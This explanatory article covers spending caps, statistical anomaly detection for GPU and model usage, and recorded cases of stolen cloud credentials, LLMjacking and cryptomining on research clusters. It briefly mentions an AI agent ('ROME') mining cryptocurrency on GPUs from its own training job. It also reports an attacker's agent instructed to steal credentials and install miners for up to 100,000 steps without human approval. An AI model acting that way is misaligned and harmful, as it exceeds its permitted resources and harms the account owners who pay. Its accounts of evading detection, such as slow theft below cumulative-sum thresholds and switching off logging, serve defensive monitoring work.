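Both accounts could be partly right. Charging the excess to a project is chargeback rather than a quota, but an employee who couldn't get a project to cover the excess would in effect be capped at $29. Accenture also wrote in July that some of its environments saw hundreds of requests a day to lift individual spending limits, so at least some people there faced limits of some kind.

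### How a per-person cap works

A gateway for model calls can record use and enforce caps. Anthropic offers one that keeps a separate total for each developer, which the provider's bill doesn't include when developers share a credential.

1. A request arrives, and the gateway looks up the developer's caps and spending so far.
2. If the developer has exceeded a daily, weekly or monthly cap, the gateway refuses the request.
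3. Otherwise it passes the request on.
4. After the answer, it counts the tokens, estimates their cost and adds it to the developer's totals.

Because the gateway adds the cost afterwards, an agent that sends many requests at once could go somewhat over its cap. The gateway also lets requests through by default if its database fails, although an administrator can choose to block them. Slurm offers the same choice when it can't save its records.

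A cap for a group applies to each member separately, so 200 developers with a $500 monthly cap can spend $100,000 a month between them. If the company can't afford that total, it also needs a limit on the shared credential.

### Whether caps are worth it

Caps are easiest to justify as protection against accidents and theft. A $1,500 cap would not affect an employee who spends the reported Microsoft median of $300, but it would stop a faulty agent long before it spent $28,000. According to Accenture guidance reported by Mohen and Cohen, fewer than 10% of users and workflows accounted for the vast majority of the bill in nearly every deployment it examined. A high cap can therefore limit the largest losses without affecting most users.

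Mohen and Cohen argue against rationing because a company can recover from overspending more easily than from falling behind. Three of their colleagues who had never built a website made one in three days with a few hundred dollars of tokens, after an agency had quoted $60,000. The comparison leaves out the colleagues' wages, and both men run AI-related companies. The example is also a stronger argument against very low caps than against caps in general, since Uber's limit would have allowed the whole project.

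Databricks sets no limit for its engineers, according to Zhang. The Information's *Cognition’s Plan to Limit Tokenmaxxing to the Most Efficient Engineers* describes companies that send easy requests to cheaper models and only the hardest to expensive ones. This routing lowers the bill without refusing requests, but it doesn't stop a thief or an agent stuck in a loop.

Hard caps can also interrupt production traffic, as OpenAI warns about its own hard limits. If a company's public service and its experiments share one limit, a runaway experiment can shut down the service. A thief with the company's key can do the same by spending the remaining allowance. Separate projects with separate limits reduce this risk, as long as the organisation-wide limit leaves room for the service.

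People who reach a cap may also borrow a colleague's account or use a personal one. The reports on these companies don't describe such cases, but a cap clearly gives people a reason to do this, and the harm to the records could outweigh the money saved. Shared logins already make it hard to tell who ran a job, and if Moreau moved the work to a personal AI account, the company would have no record of it.

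A quick way to request more reduces that temptation. Anthropic provides a queue for such requests on its Claude Enterprise plan, but someone has to answer them, and hundreds a day would require dedicated staff or automatic approval of small increases. On the example cluster, a limit on simultaneous GPUs is less likely to push people into hiding their work, because jobs over the limit wait and then run. The site could enforce that limit for every user and treat the monthly total as a budget, alerting the team's manager before anyone's work stops.

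## Detecting abnormal consumption

A thief who runs 16 GPUs on team C's account adds 384 GPU-hours a day to the team's usual 5,000. If the team's budget has enough slack, the increase won't trigger a budget alert. Anomaly detection looks for departures from a stated baseline, the pattern of use expected of a user, team or job, even when total use stays within budget. The baseline has to be stated because 6,000 GPU-hours in a day might be high for team C and low for team A.

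*Managing Cloud Cost Anomalies*, a guide from the industry group FinOps Foundation, counts only unexpected increases in cloud spending as anomalies, because reports of decreases mostly added noise. Cluster staff should also look at unexplained decreases, since Slurm may have lost records or an intruder may have deleted them.

### Anomaly, waste, policy breach and attack

An anomaly is a statistical finding and doesn't establish that anyone did anything wrong. Waste is use that produces nothing of value, a policy breach is use that breaks a rule, and an attack is deliberate use by someone with no right to it. Any of the three can occur without an anomaly.

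| Event on the example cluster | Anomaly? | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| A team runs an approved 512-GPU job before a deadline | Yes | Legitimate work |
| A researcher leaves eight idle GPUs reserved every weekend for a year | No | Waste |
| A user runs heavy calculations on a login node every day | No, once it is a habit | Policy breach |
| A thief takes 16 GPUs from a team whose use varies by hundreds of GPU-hours a day | Not on any single day | Attack |

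Wilkinson, Maheshwari and Ferreira da Silva (2022), in *Unveiling User Behavior on Summit Login Nodes as a User*, sampled the job queues and running processes on the Summit supercomputer for two years. They found legitimate users who gamed its policies and some who did all their computing on the login nodes. A baseline built from those two years would have counted this behaviour as normal.

The same anomaly can have different causes. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026), a guide to an AI agent program, notes that a wrong setting, an attack and abnormal model behaviour can each make token use surge.

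Anomalies also differ in how much data it takes to see them.

- A point anomaly is a single odd value, such as 12,000 GPU-hours in a day for team C.
- A contextual anomaly is a value that is odd only in its circumstances. For team C, 5,000 GPU-hours is an ordinary Tuesday but a strange New Year's Day.
- A collective anomaly is an odd sequence of normal values. Team C might use slightly more than its average on 14 days in a row. If each day were equally likely to fall above or below the average, the chance of that would be 1 in 16,384.

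### Detection methods

The FinOps Foundation divides detection into three steps: estimate the normal pattern, predict a range for the next value, and flag the actual value if it falls outside that range. In the formulas below, *x* is today's use.

| Method | Baseline | Alert when |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | A limit *L* that someone chose | *x* > *L* |
| Standard score | Average *μ* and standard deviation *σ* from a past period | (*x* − *μ*) ÷ *σ* > 3 |
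| Moving average | Average *m* and standard deviation *s* of the last *n* days | (*x* − *m*) ÷ *s* > 3 |
| Seasonal forecast | Forecast *f* for this kind of day, and the usual size *e* of forecast errors | (*x* − *f*) ÷ *e* > 3 |
| Cumulative sum | *μ* and *σ*, as for the standard score | The running total of excess use passes *h* |

The standard deviation measures how far values usually lie from their average, and a standard score expresses a value's distance from the average in standard deviations.

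A fixed threshold is the easiest to explain and suits limits that shouldn't depend on history, such as "no user holds more than 128 GPUs". The standard score adjusts to how much a team's usage varies. A moving average follows slow growth without anyone resetting it, and a seasonal forecast can also allow for quiet weekends. These four methods test one value at a time, so they suit point anomalies, and the seasonal forecast also suits contextual ones. A cumulative sum adds up small excesses over many days, so it can find a collective anomaly.

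### A theft that a daily alert misses

Team C averages 5,000 GPU-hours a day with a standard deviation of 600. A three-deviation alert fires at:

5,000 + 3 × 600 = 6,800 GPU-hours

If daily use follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), the chance that an ordinary day's use is more than three standard deviations above the mean is 0.00135, or one false alarm in about 740 days. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* gives the more familiar figure of 370 days because it also counts values more than three standard deviations below the mean.

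The theft raises average daily use to 5,384 GPU-hours. The total reaches 6,800 only when the team's own use is 1,416 GPU-hours above normal, which happens on about one day in 110. In 110 days the thief would have taken about 42,000 GPU-hours, worth $126,000. Even then, the manager would see a single high day followed by ordinary ones and might easily dismiss it.

A cumulative sum works as follows.

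1. Convert the day's use to a standard score, *z* = (*x* − 5,000) ÷ 600.
2. Subtract an allowance, *k*, so that small random excesses don't build up.
3. Add the result to yesterday's total. If the new total is below zero, set it to zero.
4. Send an alert if the total passes a threshold, *h*.

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

*Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026), a set of university slides, gives the best allowance as half the increase the site wants to detect, because this finds the increase soonest for a given rate of false alarms. The theft is 384 ÷ 600, or 0.64 deviations, so *k* is 0.32. With *h* set to 5, six invented days might look like this.

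| Day | GPU-hours | Standard score | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,900 | 1.50 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 5,100 | 0.17 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 6,200 | 2.00 | 2.71 |
| 4 | 4,700 | −0.50 | 1.89 |
| 5 | 6,500 | 2.50 | 4.07 |
| 6 | 6,100 | 1.83 | 5.58 (alert) |

None of these days reaches 6,800. The six days are busier than the theft alone would make them, so the alert comes sooner than usual. A standard approximation gives the average wait:

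days to an alert ≈ (e<sup>−2Δb</sup> + 2Δb − 1) ÷ 2Δ²

Here *b* is *h* + 1.166, and Δ is the average standard score minus *k*. With the theft, Δ is 0.64 − 0.32, or 0.32, and the alert comes after about 15 days. Without it, Δ is −0.32, and a false alarm comes about every 230 days. The thief gets 5,760 GPU-hours, worth $17,280, in those 15 days.

The site can reduce false alarms by accepting slower detection. According to a table published by SAS, a statistics software company, setting *k* to 0.5 and *h* to 5 produces a false alarm every 931 days on average. With those settings, an increase of 0.75 standard deviations takes an average of 17 days to detect, and an increase of 0.5 takes 38. The theft adds 0.64 standard deviations, so detecting it would take between 17 and 38 days on average.

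A cumulative sum tuned to detect a theft of one size is slow to detect a much smaller one. If the thief took only four GPUs, or 0.16 deviations, the daily excess would usually be less than the allowance. The average time to detection would rise to about 80 days and the loss to $23,000, which is more than the loss from the larger theft.

### Why research use breaks the assumptions

These figures assume that each day's use is independent of the day before and normally distributed, with a known average and spread. Research workloads tend to violate all these assumptions.

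Consumption on one day isn't independent of consumption the day before when jobs run for several days. A 128-GPU job that lasts five days adds 3,072 GPU-hours to each day's total, so a busy day is usually followed by another. If the correlation between consecutive days were 0.5, false alarms in the example would occur roughly every three to four weeks instead of every 230 days.

Usage also doesn't follow a bell curve. A team may do little for a month and then fill its quota before a conference deadline. Individual users' activity is even more uneven. Tiwari, Turk and colleagues analyzed records from a Google cluster in *User-Profile-Based Analytics for Detecting Cloud Security Breaches* and found that many users had peaks of activity separated by periods of inactivity. A standard score is therefore of little use for detecting abnormal consumption by someone who normally uses either zero or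 500 GPU-hours a day.

An estimate of the average from thirty days of data would typically be off by about 110 GPU-hours. If it were too low by that much, ordinary use would look like a small theft and cause a false alarm about every 74 days.

A forecast can remove some of the predictable variation. Suppose team C uses 5,300 GPU-hours on weekdays and 4,250 on weekend days, with random variation on top. The average is still 5,000, but the weekly pattern accounts for 474 of the 600-hour standard deviation. A separate baseline for each day of the week leaves:

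√(600² − 474²) = 367 GPU-hours

With the weekend modelled, the same theft is an increase of slightly more than one standard deviation. According to SAS's table, a cumulative sum with *k* at 0.5 and *h* at 5 detects an increase of one standard deviation in about 10 days, with a false alarm every 931 days. Modelling the weekend therefore gives faster detection and fewer false alarms.

The FinOps Foundation gives a different argument for seasonal models, warning that an alert set at three standard deviations from a 7-day average might go off every Monday after a quiet weekend. Team C's usage wouldn't trigger that false alarm, because the previous seven days include five weekdays, and Monday would be only 0.6 standard deviations above their average. The alert is more likely to miss a theft, because low weekend usage widens the range that counts as normal.

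The FinOps Foundation recommends collecting data over at least two full cycles of any pattern, which means at least two years for an annual conference. A forecast can also include known events. According to Google Cloud, the security company Palo Alto Networks trained a forecast on 13 months of its billing data and added a calendar of expected spikes. A research group could do the same with paper deadlines.

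A site should run the detector on last year's records and count the alerts before relying on any of these formulas. R Documentation's *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts* describes a free function that calculates the average wait before an alert for any allowance and threshold, but the function also assumes a normal distribution.

### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when abuse is rare. Suppose the example cluster has one abusive job every ten days. A detector examines each of the 2,000 daily jobs, catches 99% of abusive ones and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. Ten days bring 20,000 jobs:

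- 1 abusive job × 99% = 0.99 real alerts
- 19,999 legitimate jobs × 1% = about 200 false alerts
- 0.99 ÷ 201 = 0.5%

About one alert in 200 would be real. Staff would get 20 alerts a day and, at 15 minutes each, spend five hours checking them. They would probably stop reading carefully long before a real one arrived. Raising the detection rate to 100% would barely change the share of alerts that are real. For half of them to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 20,000.

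The simplest improvement is to rank alerts by the GPU-hours each job uses. Suppose only 40 of the daily jobs use more than 100 GPU-hours, and the abusive job is one of them. If staff examine only alerts about these large jobs, they will see about four false alarms and one real one in ten days. This method misses a thief who splits the work into small jobs, so the site should also rank users by their total GPU-hours.

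A second signal helps if it is independent of the first. Suppose the site also checks for logins from unfamiliar addresses, and that this check flags 90% of thefts and 5% of legitimate jobs. The results for ten days are:

| Rule | Real alerts | False alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 0.99 | 200 | 1 in 200 |
| Detector, large jobs only | 0.99 | 4 | 1 in 5 |
| Detector and unfamiliar address | 0.89 | 10 | 1 in 12 |
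| All three conditions | 0.89 | 0.2 | 4 in 5 |

The last row is optimistic, because a researcher who travels to a conference and runs a large, unusual job from the hotel triggers every signal at once. An alert on dollars adds nothing to an alert on GPU-hours, because one figure is three times the other. The steadiness of a GPU's activity is closer to a separate signal. *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking* (2024) found that heavy GPU use couldn't by itself separate cryptocurrency mining from legitimate work, but that mining varied less from moment to moment. A GPU benchmark program was just as steady, so this signal also produces false alarms.

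A monitoring system can require several signals to agree before it raises an alert, or it can accept an alert from any one of them. *ClouDens* (2026) used the second approach to find faults in a cloud service. Combining more detectors caught more of the faults but gradually increased the number of alerts. When only one job in 20,000 is abusive, a cluster's staff can rarely handle the extra alerts.

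How often the detector runs also affects how many false alerts are worth accepting. *Modeling Anomaly Detection in Cloud Services* (2025) simulated a detector that added machines when a service slowed down. High precision (few false alerts) worked better when the detector could run often, while catching as many problems as possible worked better when it ran rarely. The same reasoning probably applies to theft. If a check of the scheduler every minute misses a running job, the next check may catch it a minute later, but each miss in a daily billing check gives the thief another day of use.

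The job's owner can often resolve an alert in seconds. The site could send Moreau a message with the job number, the start time and the $1,920 charge, and ask whether the job was expected. Twenty messages a day, spread over four teams, are a small burden. The message should go through a channel that doesn't use the cluster password, or someone who stole the password could answer it. Copying the team's manager protects against an insider, who would confirm their own unauthorized job. If Moreau has an AI agent that answers routine messages, the site should require a reply from Moreau personally.

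### Cloud services that look for unusual costs

Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer anomaly detection on their customers' bills. It covers rented machines and hosted models, but not clusters that customers own.

| | AWS | Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Past spending, with weekly and monthly patterns and growth | A forecast from the last 60 days | Past spending for each project |
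| Timing | About three times a day, on data up to 24 hours old | Once a day, 36 hours after the day ends | Next day, or 20–40 minutes for some AI services |
| What it compares | Each service, account, tag or cost category | The total for a subscription | The total for a project, or one AI service within it |

In November 2025, AWS changed its method for detecting abnormal consumption to compare the latest 24 hours with equivalent periods on earlier days (AWS, 2025). Previously it compared an unfinished day with complete ones, which delayed detection. The new method also avoids false alarms when usage is normally higher in the morning.

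AWS uses a model to detect abnormal spending and sends an alert only if the cost of the anomaly passes the customer's threshold. According to AWS, the default for new customers is to send an alert when spending exceeds the expected amount by more than 40% and by at least $100. If team C rented its GPUs at $15,000 a day, the theft of $1,152 would raise spending by 7.7%, too little to trigger an alert.

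A model that monitors an account's total can also miss a theft that coincides with a drop in other usage. In AWS's example, storage costs rise and computing costs fall by the same amount, which a monitor for each service would catch. Similarly, a monitor of team C's total could miss a thief who starts in the week when half the team is on holiday.

AWS's anomaly detector has two larger gaps. It needs ten days of history before it can detect anomalies in a service new to the customer. A thief who rented 512 GPUs through such a service could spend almost $370,000 in that time, and the history would then consist entirely of the theft. The detector also excludes models that other companies sell through AWS's marketplace, including Anthropic's Claude models on Amazon Bedrock, and AWS advises customers to set a budget for them. An organisation that used Bedrock mainly for Claude could therefore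 switch on the detector and still get no anomaly alert about a stolen key.

Azure's detector uses WaveNet, a type of neural network, to forecast each day's total and flags the day if the total falls outside the expected range. According to Microsoft's *Identify anomalies and unexpected changes in cost*, Azure waits until 36 hours after the day ends to ensure the data is complete. If a thief started 512 GPUs just after midnight on Monday, Azure would first examine that day at noon on Wednesday, when the GPUs would have run for 60 hours and cost $92,160. Azure sends one email about each anomaly, and only if the person who created the alert still has access to the account, so an organisation could lose its alerts when that employee leaves.

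Google Cloud's *View and manage cost anomalies* describes two systems. The standard one compares each project's spending with its history and reports anomalies the next day. Unlike Google Cloud's default budget alerts, it doesn't subtract promotional credits, so it can detect a thief who spends only credits. A faster system, still in preview, uses estimated costs for AI services. *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026) says the faster system covers the same four services as the spend caps, so only the standard system reports unusual spending on ordinary rented GPUs. Customers can't adjust the faster system's thresholds.

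All of these services depend on timely billing data. Broadcom's CloudHealth can miss a spike if the provider records the cost weeks later, according to the company's *Anomaly Detection report did not consider a spike on a certain day*.

Alerts on total spending don't show who caused an increase. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) gives an example in which three AI agents together cost $22,500 a month. An alert set at $25,000 doesn't trigger, even though someone is sending 1,000 deliberately expensive queries. The paper suggests an alert on any query over $0.05, but the average query in its example costs that much, so the alert would flag many ordinary queries. A separate baseline for each agent and user would be more useful.

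When an alert arrives, staff have to find out who caused the abnormal consumption. Microsoft recommends searching the audit log for whoever last changed the resource, then checking the resource's tags and who has write access to it. AWS's *Investigating anomaly root causes with Amazon Q Developer* describes an assistant that does part of this automatically. The assistant is useful when one central account pays for many others, because AWS reports the cost centrally but each account keeps its own record of who started its machines.

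### Tests on usage and billing data

Few published tests measure how well these methods find abuse. *What AWS Cost Anomaly Detection is good at* (Kodaka, 2026) describes a small trial of the AWS service with a $20 alert threshold, during which an unneeded network component cost $4 to $5 a day.

| Date in March 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 | The extra cost begins |
| 9–15 | AWS lists the anomaly in its console but sends no alert |
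| 16 | The total reaches $28.99, AWS sends the first alert, and Kodaka deletes the component |
| 16–20 | Alerts continue every day |
| 21 | Alerts stop |

The model detected the anomaly quickly, and the threshold caused the week's delay. Because the threshold applies to the anomaly's total cost so far, this second stage works a little like a cumulative sum. It doesn't help if the model never classes the spending as abnormal, which Kodaka expects to happen with gradual increases. Kodaka also notes that the alert gave the type of use but not the particular component.

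In *Optimizing Cloud Cost Management*, Huang, Wang and colleagues analyzed 829 million rows of billing data from Dexcom, a maker of glucose monitors, from January 2021 to August 2024. One of their two methods used Prophet, a forecasting program that models trends and seasonal patterns, to flag days that fell well outside its predicted range. Dexcom confirmed that most of the flagged days were real anomalies, but the researchers didn't publish a count of false alarms or missed cases.

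Prophet's average error was about 6,100 a day, presumably in dollars, on daily costs in the hundreds of thousands. That is a good forecast, but the theft from team C costs $1,152 a day, less than a fifth of the average error, so a company-wide model is unlikely to detect it on any one day.

Tiwari and colleagues studied attackers who use someone else's rented machines, the problem closest to a stolen account. They built a separate profile for each user and compared several detection methods. Moving averages and similar simple statistics had F1 scores as low as 0.40. The best method, a one-class support vector machine, learns a boundary around normal examples and flags anything outside it. It averaged 0.83 on patterns from web server logs and 0.95 on patterns from the Google cluster.

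These scores probably overstate how well the method would work in practice. The test data came from formulas that imitated the real logs, and changes of less than 30% counted as normal, so the 7.7% theft would too. Half of the cases in the main test were anomalies. A detector with 95% detection and a 5% false-alarm rate scores 0.95 on such a test, but on the example cluster only about one in 1,050 of its alerts would be real.

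More research has been done on detecting failing hardware, but its results don't carry over to theft. *RUAD* (2022) learned the normal sensor readings of each of 980 nodes in an Italian supercomputer over ten months. It scored 0.767, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, at detecting nodes that could no longer run jobs. This doesn't show that it could detect theft, because a node that a thief is using usually still works. The study does confirm that real anomalies are rare, as about 4,300 of its 12.2 million readings were abnormal.

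*DeepHYDRA* (Stehle, Vandelli and colleagues, 2024) also concentrates on faults, in a computing cluster at the physics laboratory CERN. It describes a system that summarises thousands of measurements without hiding a problem that affects only a few machines. One part of the system compares each machine with similar ones at the same moment, and another examines the summary for slow changes. A site could apply that design to usage data by monitoring each user as well as each team's total.

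### Baselines that absorb abuse

Most of these baselines update automatically, so a theft that lasts long enough becomes part of them. With a 7-day moving average, the stolen 384 GPU-hours a day raise the average by about 55 each day. After a week the average is 5,384, and the theft no longer shows. A cumulative sum measured against that moving average would gain only about 0.7 from the theft before the excess fell below the allowance, far short of the threshold of 5. A 60-day baseline gives staff longer to notice, but after 15 days it has still risen by a quarter of the daily theft.

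A patient thief could exploit this by starting with one GPU and adding another each week, reaching 16 GPUs in the sixteenth week. The theft would never add more than 24 GPU-hours (0.04 standard deviations) to the gap between Team C's use and its 7-day average.

Kodaka believes the AWS model would eventually have classified the unneeded component as normal. That is plausible, but the trial didn't test it, since Kodaka deleted the component on the day of the first alert. The alerts may have stopped on 21 March because the cost had ended.

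Google Cloud lets customers mark an anomaly as an expected increase, which can help its model adapt faster. An insider with permission to give this feedback could use it to make the model treat a private project's consumption as normal.

A site can reduce the risk by keeping a second baseline that doesn't update automatically and using it for the cumulative sum. Staff would calculate this baseline from a period they have reviewed, and should leave out any days still under investigation. When team C really grows, the alert will go off, and the manager can approve a new baseline after linking the increase to named projects. This takes some work every few months, but it forces someone to explain growth that a moving average would absorb into the baseline.

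If the thief was already using the account when the records began, even a fixed baseline includes the theft, so it does not show up as a change. The team can find the theft only by going through its regular jobs and asking who needs each one.

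## Stolen credentials and hidden mining: recorded cases

Some thefts of computing time can be detected without any baseline because the machines should be idle. Clemson University found one, apparently in 2017, on Palmetto, a research cluster with 23,072 processor cores. According to EdScoop's *How Clemson keeps cryptominers off its supercomputer*, several nodes were running at full capacity although no student or researcher was using them. Someone was mining the cryptocurrency Monero through a student's account.

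### Mining on research clusters

Processor and memory readings made the staff suspicious, but they couldn't tell from these what the activity was. Nitin Madhok, a systems architect at Clemson, and his team combined the readings with server logs and network traffic in Splunk, a program for searching and comparing such data. Within days they had identified the mining and the account used for it.

The method worked because the nodes had no legitimate user. Scott Helme, a security researcher quoted in the article, points out that a very busy supercomputer might look normal. A search for busy machines without users would have missed the ROME agent, because it mined on GPUs already allocated to its own training job.

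The student denied knowing about the mining. Madhok found this credible partly because he searched the network's address lookups for words such as "coin" and "crypto" and concluded that nobody had exchanged the Monero for other money. This is weak evidence because the owner of a digital wallet can empty it from any computer, so a thief or the student could have sold the coins off campus. The address each login came from would have been more useful.

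EdScoop doesn't report how the thief got into the account, how long the mining lasted or how much computing it used. A record of when each process started on the affected nodes would have shown the mining's duration and computing use.

Other Palmetto users have mined deliberately. University policy and state ethics rules forbid using the cluster for personal profit, and Madhok says a warning, a temporary block and some advice have been enough to deal with these cases. Login addresses would also help staff decide whether to discipline a student for mining or help one whose password was stolen.

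The article also cites a study in which Vectra, a security company, found that 85% of mining cases between August 2017 and January 2018 were in higher education, compared with 3% in the technology sector. This is weak evidence about research clusters, because mining on a campus network can also come from students' own laptops.

### LLMjacking: possible cost and measured loss

Sysdig, a cloud security company, coined the term LLMjacking in 2024 for gaining illegal access to a large language model, usually with stolen cloud credentials. The thief sends requests to the model or sells access to others, rather than copying the model's weights, and the account owner pays for the usage.

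The best-known figures for the cost to victims are estimates, not actual bills. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) repeats an earlier calculation that a thief using Claude 2 could cost a victim over $46,000 a day, and raises the estimate to over $100,000 a day for newer models such as Claude 3 Opus.

Sysdig counted more than 85,000 requests that thieves sent to Amazon's Bedrock over several months, including 61,000 in three hours on 11 July 2024. At $100,000 a day, three hours would cost $12,500.

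$12,500 ÷ 61,000 requests = about $0.20 per request

Even in the busiest three hours, requests would have had to cost an average of 20 cents each to match the estimate. On most days Sysdig saw only hundreds of requests, and 500 requests at that price would cost about $100. Nuth (2026), in *Securing AI Workloads in AWS*, nevertheless presents the estimate as an observation, writing that Sysdig "observed" costs climbing towards $100,000 a day on victims' accounts.

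By 2026 some victims had actually run up charges that large. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) quotes the main findings of Google Cloud's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), written by its threat intelligence group and the security firm Mandiant. Charges in some incidents passed $100,000 in a single day, and the total at some organisations reached $1 million before they cut off the thief.

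*Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) describes the most expensive theft with a known duration. A thief who supplied keys to an underground resale service made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours, costing the victim nearly $1 million. That is about $2 a call, so the requests must have been long or the models expensive. The charges grew by about $2,000 a minute, so a cost report the next day would come too late to prevent them. The victim may lose less if the provider waives part of the charge.

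Resale explains much of the speed, because a service with many subscribers can use almost everything a key allows, which is more than one person could use. This service charged about $60 a month for unlimited use, compared with $100 to $250 for a legitimate subscription. Google's researchers believe it could make a profit only with stolen keys.

### How victims found out

Several victims discovered the theft through a bill or a payment. In the forum thread *Google AI Studio API key compromised*, one customer describes finding a $6,486.81 charge on their billing page after a call from the bank. Blackpanda, an incident-response company, describes a logistics group whose staff discovered access keys and service accounts that nobody had requested, along with a rented machine large enough to stand out on a billing report. They revoked the keys and stopped the machine that morning. METR, by contrast,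 took weeks to notice its $600,000 loss.

Decoy accounts provide better records of timing because the researchers who set them up can watch from the start. In a 2024 trial by the security company Permiso, which SC Media reported, Amazon restricted the decoy account on 1 August, but the restrictions didn't cover Bedrock. The account lost access to Bedrock on 6 August, a day after the thieves' calls had reached the thousands. Amazon extended its restrictions in October.

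Cost alerts are least useful while a thief is testing a stolen key. *LLMjacking*, Malware News' repost of Sysdig's first report on the subject, describes a script that checked credentials for ten AI services without running a real query. Markovic reports that another group sent requests too small to set off the victim's alerts. An alert on a key's first use from an unfamiliar address is more likely to catch this testing because it doesn't depend on the amount spent.

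Some thieves also check whether logging is on before they act. According to Sysdig, some then left the account alone, while others switched off the log of prompts and answers. Amazon's separate CloudTrail log still recorded the calls and which model they used, but not the text. AWS's *Resource Hijacking* lists four types of model call to look for in CloudTrail, and an investigator who searched only for the best-known one, InvokeModel, could miss a theft that used another. Staff rarely need to change logging settings, so an alert on every change should cause few false alarms.

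Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns that an intruder with a privileged developer account can also remove billing limits and turn off usage alerts. A spending cap therefore protects an organisation only if the accounts that call models can't change it.

### A takeover in eight minutes

*AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026, for Sysdig) describes how an intruder took control of a company's AWS account on 28 November 2025. The intruder found working keys in publicly readable storage and gained administrator rights eight minutes later. Clues such as scripts that referred to a non-existent code repository suggested that the intruder was using a language model.

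Brucato and Clark counted 19 principals, which are identities that can act within AWS, in the attack. These were five users and 14 sessions in which the intruder borrowed one of six roles, so the total covers only 11 different users and roles. News coverage exaggerated the spread of the attack. Expert Insights' *Hackers Exploit AWS Identity Controls to Hijack AI Tools and GPU Resources* (2026) says that the intruder moved across 19 AWS accounts.

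The intruder called at least nine hosted models. The report doesn't give the number of calls or their cost, but it has enough detail to estimate the cost of the GPUs. The intruder tried five times to rent a powerful machine, but Amazon had none available. They then started a smaller one with eight GPUs at $32.77 an hour and shut it down after five minutes, for unclear reasons.

$32.77 × 5 ÷ 60 = $2.73

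The measured GPU cost was under $3. Running the machine for a month would have cost about $23,600, which is a fair description of the risk.

Brucato and Clark list alerts that fit the attack but do not say which one first exposed it or how long the intruder kept access. Logging of model requests was off, and the intruder confirmed this before using the models. With logging on, investigators could have counted the tokens and read the prompts, which might have shown whether the intruder was reselling access. Searching by IP address would have helped little, because the intruder changed address with every request.

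### The FortiGuard case

FortiGuard Labs, the research team of the security company Fortinet, investigated a simpler theft. *LLMjacking*, Red Sky Alliance's repost of the lab's findings, describes a leaked AWS key that had full administrator rights and never expired. The thief used it to create a new user, subscribe to models through Amazon's marketplace and start calling them.

The account omits the theft's date, duration and cost, as well as how the key leaked and what first revealed the intrusion. Its estimates of $46,000 and $100,000 a day come from Sysdig and date from 2024. AWS's anomaly detector may not have helped, because it excludes models that other companies sell through AWS's marketplace.

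A company's first use of Bedrock is usually innocent, so Red Sky Alliance sensibly recommends acting on it only when there is another sign, such as a newly created user or an unfamiliar address. In this theft, the new user and the new subscription would have met that test before the thief called any model.

### The hijacked AI gateway

An AI gateway is a valuable target because it holds the credentials for an organisation's hosted models. In July 2026 the security company Darktrace described a break-in on a rented machine that ran the gateway software LiteLLM and had access to Bedrock. The intruder used the machine to mine Monero. KBI.Media's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface* reproduces the full report.

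The machine accepted remote logins from anywhere on the internet, and many short connection attempts suggested that someone was guessing passwords. It later downloaded 3.42 megabytes from an address that appeared to host mining software. A few minutes later, it began connecting repeatedly to a mining pool, a service that divides mining work among many computers. Those connections set off Darktrace's alarm on 12 June, and the owner shut the machine down.

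The connections were encrypted and used the same port as ordinary web traffic. Clemson's keyword search would have missed them, because the pool's name contained neither "coin" nor "crypto". Darktrace detected them by their number and unusual destination.

Darktrace had network records but no logs from the machine, so it couldn't confirm whether anyone had guessed a password or how the miner started. A login log and a list of started programs would probably have answered both questions. The report doesn't include how much computing the miner used or how long the intruder had been in the system.

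The next day, another user on the same AWS account tried and failed to call models on Bedrock from an address in Vietnam. Darktrace found too little evidence to link the two events. SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (2026) quotes Sean Malone, the security chief of another vendor, who saw the attack as part of a pattern of cloud intrusion that goes back to at least 2018. He thought the gateway mattered only because it concentrated so many credentials and permissions in one place.

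Other attackers have sought credentials as well as computing power. The security company Wiz watched intruders look for a LiteLLM gateway's master key and identify the models behind it, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure*. After a break-in, staff should therefore replace every credential the gateway could reach, even if the intruder seems only to have mined cryptocurrency.

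### Exposed models and the Symantec agent

Some attackers need no credentials. Sysdig describes one who found a model server that accepted requests from anyone on the internet and used it to plan attacks on other systems. The server had no quota and produced no invoice.

This kind of theft would be especially hard to detect on the example cluster. Suppose team C runs a model on eight GPUs all day.

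8 GPUs × 24 hours × $3 = $576

The charge and the job record are the same whether the team or strangers use the server. Only the server's request log or the site's network logs would show the strangers' use.

In October 2026, Symantec reported an AI agent built to find and use such servers. That summer, the agent's operators had sent their full instructions, along with about 74 tools, to a Symantec honeypot, a decoy that looks like an unprotected service. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the operators instructed the model to scan for new targets, steal credentials and install miners for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval.

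The decoy didn't carry out any of these actions (Poireault, 2026, *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*). Symantec therefore learned what the operators wanted, but not whether the agent worked or what it cost anyone. Request logs from real exposed servers could show whether they received the same instructions. Those logs would be safest on another machine, because a mining script that arrived the next day was designed to erase logs.

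### The cases compared

| Case | Way in | Measured use | What revealed it | Time to discovery | Record that would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clemson, about 2017 | Student's account, method not stated | Not stated | Busy nodes with no user | Not stated, but staff found the cause within days | Login addresses and process start times |
| AWS takeover, November 2025 | Keys in public storage | Five minutes of eight GPUs, and an unstated number of model calls | Not stated | Not stated | Log of model requests |
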